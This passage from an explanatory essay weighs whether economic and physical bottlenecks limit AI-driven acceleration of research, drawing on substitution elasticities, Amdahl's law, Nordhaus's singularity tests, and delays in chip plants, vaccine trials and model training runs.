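Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this idea to a whole economy in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). In their model, production combines many tasks, and machines gradually take over more of them. If the tasks are essential and can't easily replace one another, growth depends on the ones that are hardest to improve. For example, farming employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Machines made farm work much more productive, but people wanted only so much food, so farming's share of the economy shrank and overall growth came to depend on other sectors. Anything AI makes cheap could likewise shrink as a share of the economy, leaving growth to depend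 on everything else.

The outcome depends on how well cheap tasks can substitute for expensive ones, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The table shows how output changes when 80% of tasks improve and the other 20% don't.

| Improvement in the 80% | Output if elasticity is ½ | Output if elasticity is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 3.6 times as high | 6.3 times |
| 1,000-fold | 4.98 times | 251 times |
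| 1 million-fold | 5 times | 63,000 times |

Cotra's calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between researchers' work and computing power for experiments, which sets no limit on how much additional researchers could speed up software progress. An elasticity of ½ makes the calculation the same as Amdahl's law. In that case, if the two inputs were equally important, unlimited artificial researchers could only double the pace of software progress. Overall progress would then be at most 1.5 times as fast, assuming again that software and computing power had contributed equally. A speed-up of 1.7 from AI would therefore mean that experiments limit progress less than this, or that AI also gets more out of each experiment.

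The growth in Anthropic's code raises the same question. According to a comment on Kwa's calculation, if half of an engineer's work was not coding, and every piece of code needed its share of that other work, code output could at most have doubled. It rose eightfold, so not every piece of code can have needed its full share. But the extra code may add little if engineers use it to test many more ideas without finding good ones any more often.

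### Nordhaus's tests

William Nordhaus looked for signs of a singularity in economic statistics in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), and his reasoning also depends on substitution. Information technology improves much faster than the rest of the economy, but it makes up only a small share of spending. A sector that grows by 30% a year and accounts for 2% of the economy adds 0.6 percentage points to growth. For growth to accelerate, that share has to rise, which will happen only if people and companies use the cheaper technology in place of other things.

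Nordhaus tested this for both consumers and producers. He found little sign that consumers were shifting their spending towards the goods whose prices fell fastest. On the production side, the signs of an approaching singularity would be capital earning a growing share of income as machines replaced workers, information technology becoming a growing share of capital, and productivity growing faster and faster. Capital's share had risen, though slowly, and so had information technology's share of capital, but productivity growth had not accelerated. Most of the tests were negative, and the trends that did point towards a singularity were slow enough to put it about a century away.

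His data end before the present wave of AI, so they can't show its effects. The tests are still useful because anyone can repeat them with new figures, and because they measure the whole economy, where a bottleneck would show up even if nobody had identified it. But they would give a late warning, because a company could automate nearly all of its research long before the change appeared in national income.

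### Factories, patients and training runs

Some steps are slow for physical reasons. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced plant in Arizona in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. Better chip designs don't help until someone has built the plant and installed the machines.

Medicine has an even clearer case. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it eleven months later. Design took less than 1% of that time, so an AI that did it instantly would have saved two days. Most of the remaining time went on manufacturing and on trials in which researchers had to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease.

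AI research has its own delay, because each new model has to be trained. From public information, gw puts the gap between OpenAI's major models of 2026 at five to six months, and cites estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If all the other work became instant, a six-month cycle with a four-month training run would shrink to four months, so new models would arrive only 1.5 times as often. Each could still bring a larger improvement, because more research would go into it. The time between models is the generation time that, in Ord's analysis, separates very fast growth from a true singularity.

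### Getting round a bottleneck

The usual reply is that a bottleneck is only a task nobody has automated yet. Robots could run laboratories and build factories, and AI could find training methods that need shorter runs. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop Anthropic's progress from accelerating further over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

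People can also shorten a process without speeding up its slowest step. The Covid vaccine took less than a year, when most vaccines had taken many, because companies overlapped the stages of testing and manufactured doses before they knew whether the vaccine worked. The trials still had to wait for infections, but there was much less waiting between trials. Governments paid billions to make this possible, and regulators gave the vaccines priority. Many delays in other fields have similar causes, and money or new rules would reduce them more than intelligence would.

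Bottlenecks can even make a change more abrupt. Under Amdahl's law, if AI makes half of a job instant, the whole job gets done only twice as fast. At 90% it gets done 10 times as fast, and at 99% 100 times as fast. If the share of research that AI can do follows a logistic curve towards 100%, the possible speed-up grows exponentially even while that share is flattening, just as the number of tasks per failure did for a machine that was becoming more reliable. Slow progress so far is therefore compatible with much faster progress later.

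That rush happens only if the curve reaches almost exactly 100%. If 5% of the work can't be sped up, because patients need time to recover or a furnace process takes a fixed time, research can go at most 20 times as fast as now, which would still fit up to twenty years of progress into one.
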